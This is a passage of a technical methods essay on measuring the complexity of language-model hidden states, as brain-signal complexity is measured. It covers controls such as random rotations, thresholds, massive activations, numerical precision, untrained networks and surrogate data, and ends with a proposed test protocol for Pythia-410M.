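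Rotating a transformer's hidden states can give the same model many different Lempel-Ziv scores without changing its output. *SliceGPT* (2024) rotates the hidden states and undoes the rotation in the next set of weights. This works because many language models normalise each hidden state with RMSNorm, which divides it by its length, and rotation preserves length. *QuaRot* (2024) adds that any scaling factors in RMSNorm must first move into the neighbouring weights, and *ARO* (2026) points out that the same rotation must apply to the input vectors, every layer and the output. GPT-2 uses the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average over the units. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this subtraction singles out one direction, so it has to move into the weights before the rotation.

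This freedom to rotate applies to the hidden states that pass between blocks of the network. Inside a feed-forward network, each unit applies a nonlinear function to its own input, so rotating the units would change the result. Thresholding these units is therefore easier to justify than thresholding the hidden states.

Training may also favour certain axes, so a trained model's units may not be arbitrary. Adam, a common training method, adapts the step size separately for each weight. In a small fitting problem, *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) found that a rotation did not change the matrix that plain gradient descent produced, but changed Adam's by about a third of its size. However, Adam did about equally well with and without the rotation, so this is not evidence that the units are the right axes for a complexity score.

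The control is to multiply the recorded table by a random rotation matrix and recompute the score, perhaps twenty times with different rotations. The model doesn't have to run again, because rotated weights would produce exactly the rotated table. If the conditions keep their order under nearly all the rotations, the choice of axes does not explain the result.

### Tokens, layers and steps

A language model's activity can be treated as a series over tokens or over layers. In a recurrent network, the natural unit of time is the network's own step, which for Phua's agents was one move in the simulated room. None of these units corresponds to a number of milliseconds.

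Ugail and Howard acknowledge this for tokens and recommend repeating their metastability analysis with slower and faster waves than the ones they chose. Their 256 tokens span only about 13 to 38 cycles of the chosen waves, as many as a 10-hertz EEG rhythm completes in 1.3 to 3.8 seconds.

Tokens are also an uneven unit of time. Models split words into different numbers of tokens, so the same sentence can give a longer series in one model than in another. If the hidden state changes less between fragments of a word than between words, the model that splits words into more tokens will have a slower signal, which compresses better. In a series over layers, neighbouring states tend to be similar because each layer adds to the hidden state it receives. Such a series is also very short, with only 24 or 32 layers.

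A simple check is to recompute the score from every second token, or from one averaged state per word. If the ranking of the conditions changes, it depends on what counts as a time step. Shuffling the time steps tests whether the score depends on their order at all.

### No activity at rest

A brain is active without any stimulus and never responds in quite the same way twice. A language model does nothing until it receives a token, and the same text produces the same hidden states each time, apart from rounding. *ControlJEPA* (2026) writes this as

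next hidden state = F(current hidden state, next token)

where the weights determine F. All the variation in the activity then comes from the tokens, which either the researcher supplies or the model samples.

Twenty runs on one text give the same result twenty times, so the sample size is the number of texts. When a model writes its own text, runs from the same prompt differ but are not independent, so Ugail and Howard recommend accounting for which prompt each run came from.

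### Can a hidden state lose information about the text?

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a transformer's weights start at random and go through any finite number of gradient-descent steps, two different prompts produce different hidden states at the last position with probability 1. That hidden state therefore almost surely identifies the prompt.

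The proof treats the distance between the two hidden states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a very thin set, like a curve drawn on a plane. A random draw of weights lands on such a set with probability 0. One set of weights that separates the prompts is enough to show that the function is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in the last token, a network that merely passes on that token separates them. If they differ earlier, one attention head can pick out the first token that differs. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that a gradient-descent step cannot concentrate a spread-out distribution of weights on a thin set.

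They also compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts (about 5 billion pairs) and found no two identical in any of the models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. Their algorithm recovered the exact text of 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2's hidden states, including prompts of random tokens. It needed the hidden states at every position in a layer, because they have no efficient method that uses only the last position.

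The theorem fails when two tokens have the same input vector, because the model cannot distinguish them, but this practically never happens by accident. Repeated tokens are a more common exception. The proof sketch relies on position vectors added at the input to separate prompts of different lengths. GPT-2 has such vectors, as *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) notes, but Llama and Pythia do not. In those two models, attention over a repeated token only averages identical vectors, so without a start marker, "hello" and "hello hello" have the same last hidden state for any weights.

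When other text precedes a repeated token, its hidden states differ between repetitions but converge. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves that as the number of repetitions grows, the token's hidden state approaches the one it would have as the only token in the input.

Where the theorem holds, the text and the activity it produces have the same Kolmogorov complexity given the weights, up to a constant. With the weights as input, one short program can compute the activity from the text, and another can recover the text by trying every prompt until one reproduces the activity. By this measure, random text produces the most complex activity in every layer of every such model, trained or untrained.

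The practical scores can still rank texts differently, because the theorem guarantees that hidden states differ but not by how much. A distance of 0.001 between two states can be enough to tell their prompts apart, but it adds almost nothing to the effective rank when states typically lie several units apart. So when the score falls from one layer to the next, the model may only have made some differences smaller, without discarding information.

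### Text that the model wrote itself

When a language model generates text, each token it samples becomes part of its next input. More varied text leads to more varied activity, so raising the sampling temperature can raise a complexity score without changing how the model processes its input.

A researcher can't tell from the prompt how random a model's output will be. *The Randomness Floor* (2026) measured how far a model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. With meaningless prompts, transformers kept 88 to 93 per cent of the distance they had with meaningful ones. Researchers therefore have to measure the entropy of the predictions at each token. They can then adjust the temperature until the conditions have the same average entropy, or compare only passages with equal entropy.

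Replaying saved text is a stricter control. Suppose a model has written one set of texts after reasoning prompts and another after repetition prompts. The researcher then runs the model on each text after each kind of prompt, which gives four combinations. If the score changes only with the text, it reflects the text, but if the prompt changes the score for identical text, the prompt has affected the processing itself. The model samples nothing during the replay, so temperature can't affect the score.

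### A few enormous activations

In most language models, a few activations are far larger than the rest. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 27 openly available models on the same 5,000 texts. For each of five models, the table compares the largest activation they list with the median activation size in the same hidden state.

| Model | Largest activation | Median | Ratio |
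|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,300 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,200 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | 5,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,992 | 50.5 | 59 |

An activation is commonly called massive if it exceeds 100 and is more than 1,000 times the median. Chen and colleagues report massive activations in 20 of the 24 models in their main comparison, but by their own figures two of the 20, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3.5-27B, fall short of the required ratio.

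*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that larger models have larger peaks within the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. Chen and colleagues found no simple relation between model size and peak size across families. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced the peaks in six models to a single number in the input to one feed-forward network. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the peaks first appear at one particular layer, and the affected hidden state then changes little in the layers above.

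Very large activations can almost completely determine a score based on eigenvalues. If a text has 1,000 tokens whose hidden states are all perpendicular and have length 1, the matrix-based entropy is nearly 10 bits. If the first state has length 1,000 instead, it accounts for 0.999 of the total squared length, and the entropy drops to 0.02 bits, although the other 999 states are unchanged.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove the general rule. If the squared length of the first hidden state is c times the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, the largest eigenvalue's share is at least

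c / (c + 1)

They found that the entropy of Pythia-410M falls at the layers where the first token's hidden state becomes very large, and that in the middle layers it nearly equals the upper limit that follows from the theorem. The dip that Skean and colleagues found in the same model may therefore come mostly from this one hidden state. Later tokens cannot affect the first token's state in a causal model, so if every text starts with the same marker, the state is the same for all of them and contains no information about the text.

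Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also prevented the massive state from forming in Llama 3 8B by removing one feed-forward network's contribution to the first token. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. This is good evidence that the massive state causes the fall, but the intervention also changed the later layers' attention patterns. One can isolate the massive state's effect on the score by leaving the model unchanged and dropping the first row of the table.

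Dropping one row is not always enough. Yona and colleagues found that a long run of one token activates the same neurons as the first token and also gives the repeated tokens very long hidden states. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* reports massive activations in every token's hidden state. Rescaling each hidden state to length 1 helps with repeated tokens and resembles the normalisation the next block applies anyway. If the same unit has an enormous activation for every token, researchers also have to check the score without that unit.

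Extreme values can also distort thresholds, depending on how researchers choose them. *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses* used each channel's mean, a common choice for brain recordings. Suppose a unit varies between −1 and 1 for 255 tokens and takes the value 1,000 once. Its mean is about 3.9, so its string has a single one and 255 zeros, regardless of how it varied over the other 255 tokens. The median would be almost unaffected. *Recovery of consciousness and cognition after general anesthesia in humans* used the mean but also tested the effect of the threshold, and studies of artificial networks have even more reason to do so.

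### Precision and width

Many people run language models at low numerical precision to save memory. If a single scale covers values up to 17,664 with 127 positive steps, each step is about 139, and an ordinary activation of 3 is rounded to 0. Most of the table is then zeros, and its complexity falls sharply. Chen and colleagues found that, with this kind of rounding, models with larger peaks generally had larger errors. *QuaRot* avoids the problem by rotating the hidden states before rounding, which spreads the peaks over many units. A compressed copy of a model may therefore have different axes as well as coarser rounding. Recording activations for the same text at 16-bit and 32-bit precision shows how many thresholded bits depend on rounding.

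Differences in the number of units can distort comparisons between models. For independent noise of equal strength, N tokens and D units give a participation ratio of roughly N × D / (N + D). With 1,024 tokens, this is 512 for a layer of 1,024 units and 819 for a layer of 4,096. Randomly choosing the same number of units from each layer removes this difference.

### Untrained networks

An untrained network with the same design as the trained one but random weights shows how much of a score arises without learning. Teney and colleagues found that the complexity of the function a network computes depends on other parts of its design besides the type of unit. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept the complexity low at any depth. Layer normalisation made the complexity insensitive to the size of the weights, and multiplying activations with one another, as attention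 does, increased it. The number of units per layer made no difference. These results are about the complexity of the function, not of the internal activity, but they are a good reason not to assume that an untrained network is a neutral baseline.

For this control, researchers run an untrained copy of the model on the same texts. If random text outscores a story by as much as it does in the trained model, the ranking comes from the input and the model's design. In Pythia, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that massive activations appear by about step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, so an untrained copy has none. These activations alone could lower the trained model's score, so researchers should deal with them before comparing the two.

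### Surrogate data

Surrogates test whether a simple property of a recording is enough to produce its complexity score. *Surrogate time series* describes a hierarchy of surrogates. The simplest one shuffles a unit's activations in time, which keeps the values but destroys their order.

Phase randomisation creates a new series with the same mean, variance and autocorrelation as the original, but removes any other pattern. It splits the original into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount without changing its strength, and adds them up again. *Glutamatergic Neurons in the Preoptic Hypothalamus Promote Wakefulness* used such surrogates to look for changes in EEG complexity beyond changes in frequency. *Generating surrogate data for time series with several simultaneously measured variables* extends the method to many channels. Shifting every unit's wave at a given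 frequency by the same amount also preserves the correlations between units.

By chance, the original would score below all 19 surrogates only one time in twenty. This test works for Lempel-Ziv complexity and permutation entropy, but not for effective rank or the participation ratio, because those two depend only on the covariance matrix, and surrogates that preserve the correlations between units have the same covariance matrix as the original. For these two measures, one can instead shuffle each unit's activity separately, which destroys the relations between units.

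Surrogates are hard to apply to the activity of language models. *Constrained randomization of time series for hypothesis testing* notes that a popular variant, which also preserves the distribution of values, can give wrong results for short and strongly correlated series. The activity over a few hundred tokens may well be such a series. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that shuffling whole series produced false positives when the series drifted during training, and that shuffling within blocks of time did not. Hidden states may also drift as a text grows, so shuffling within blocks of, say, 64 tokens seems safer. Here too, massive activations have to be removed first, because phase randomisation would turn a single value of 1,000 in a series of 256 tokens into noise with a typical size of about 60 at every token.

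A clear difference from the surrogates may come from the input text rather than the model. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) represented the words of texts as vectors and found bursts in the order of meanings. Shuffling the tokens removed the bursts, and surrogates with the same long-range memory in their word frequencies did not reproduce them. Text therefore has temporal structure before any layer processes it. Researchers can apply the same test to the input vectors to see whether the layers add to this structure.

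Shuffling the recording tests the score on activity that has already happened, whereas shuffling the text before the model reads it creates a new stimulus, which the model processes differently. Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled the text, averaging over 20 random orders for each prompt in one of their checks.

### Predicting the ranking

A researcher who can choose among many layers, thresholds and measures will probably find some combination that gives the desired result. If a score had nothing to do with the kind of text, stories would still score higher than both repeated and random text one time in three. With ten independent combinations, at least one would rank stories highest 98 per cent of the time. Layers of one model are not independent, so the real figure is lower, but choosing among them still makes a chance result more likely.

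The remedy is to write down the expected ranking, the layers and the settings before recording any activity. Phua treated the perturbation score as a test that could fail, and reported that the ranking came out reversed. This made the experiment informative despite its other weaknesses.

### A protocol for repeated, random and unfamiliar text

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Lempel-Ziv complexity or effective rank detects rich processing in Pythia-410M. The researcher prepares 100 texts of each of three kinds: repeated texts, each repeating a different word; random texts, made of tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary; and unfamiliar texts, which are stories published after the model's training. Every text is 1,024 tokens long and has the same start marker.

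Two further sets make the test harder. One is the same stories with their tokens shuffled, so that vocabulary cannot explain a difference. The other contains partly random, partly repetitive texts, mixed so that each has the same average next-token loss as one of the stories. The prediction is that stories will score above all four other sets in the middle third of the layers.

The model only processes supplied text, so no sampled text feeds back into it. The researcher records every unit at 32 bits, rescales each hidden state to length 1, and sets each unit's threshold from its activity across all 500 texts. Using all the texts matters most for repeated text, in which many units hardly change. A threshold set within one such text would turn tiny differences into ones and zeros, as in the rotation example, and the repeated text could get a high score.

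| Control | What the researcher does | What would count against the score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Scores the same texts with random weights | Stories lead by as much as in the trained model |
| Rotations | Recomputes Lempel-Ziv complexity after 20 random rotations | The order of the five sets keeps changing |
| Thresholds | Tries the median, the mean and two other cut-offs | The order depends on the cut-off |
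| Precision | Records again at 16 bits | Many thresholded bits flip |
| Surrogates | Randomises phases for Lempel-Ziv complexity and shuffles units separately for effective rank | Stories lead by as much in the surrogates |
| Simple baselines | Predicts the kind of text from next-token loss, the share of distinct tokens, the original lengths of the hidden states and autocorrelation | The complexity score does not improve predictions for new texts |

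Judging by earlier experiments, stories will probably score higher than repeated text but lower than random text in many layers. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one would then help explain why random text scores higher than stories. If the gap was wide before training and narrow afterwards, the model would have learned to make the differences between random tokens less prominent, a little like the visual cortex does with TV noise. The measure would still have failed the test, because the prediction was that stories would score highest.

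The texts with matched loss may be just as difficult a test, because about 280 random tokens among 1,024 could spread over as many as 280 directions, possibly more than a story uses. A score that also ranked stories above these texts would make a distinction that next-token loss cannot. Repeating the protocol in a model with a different tokenizer and normalisation would show whether the result was specific to Pythia.
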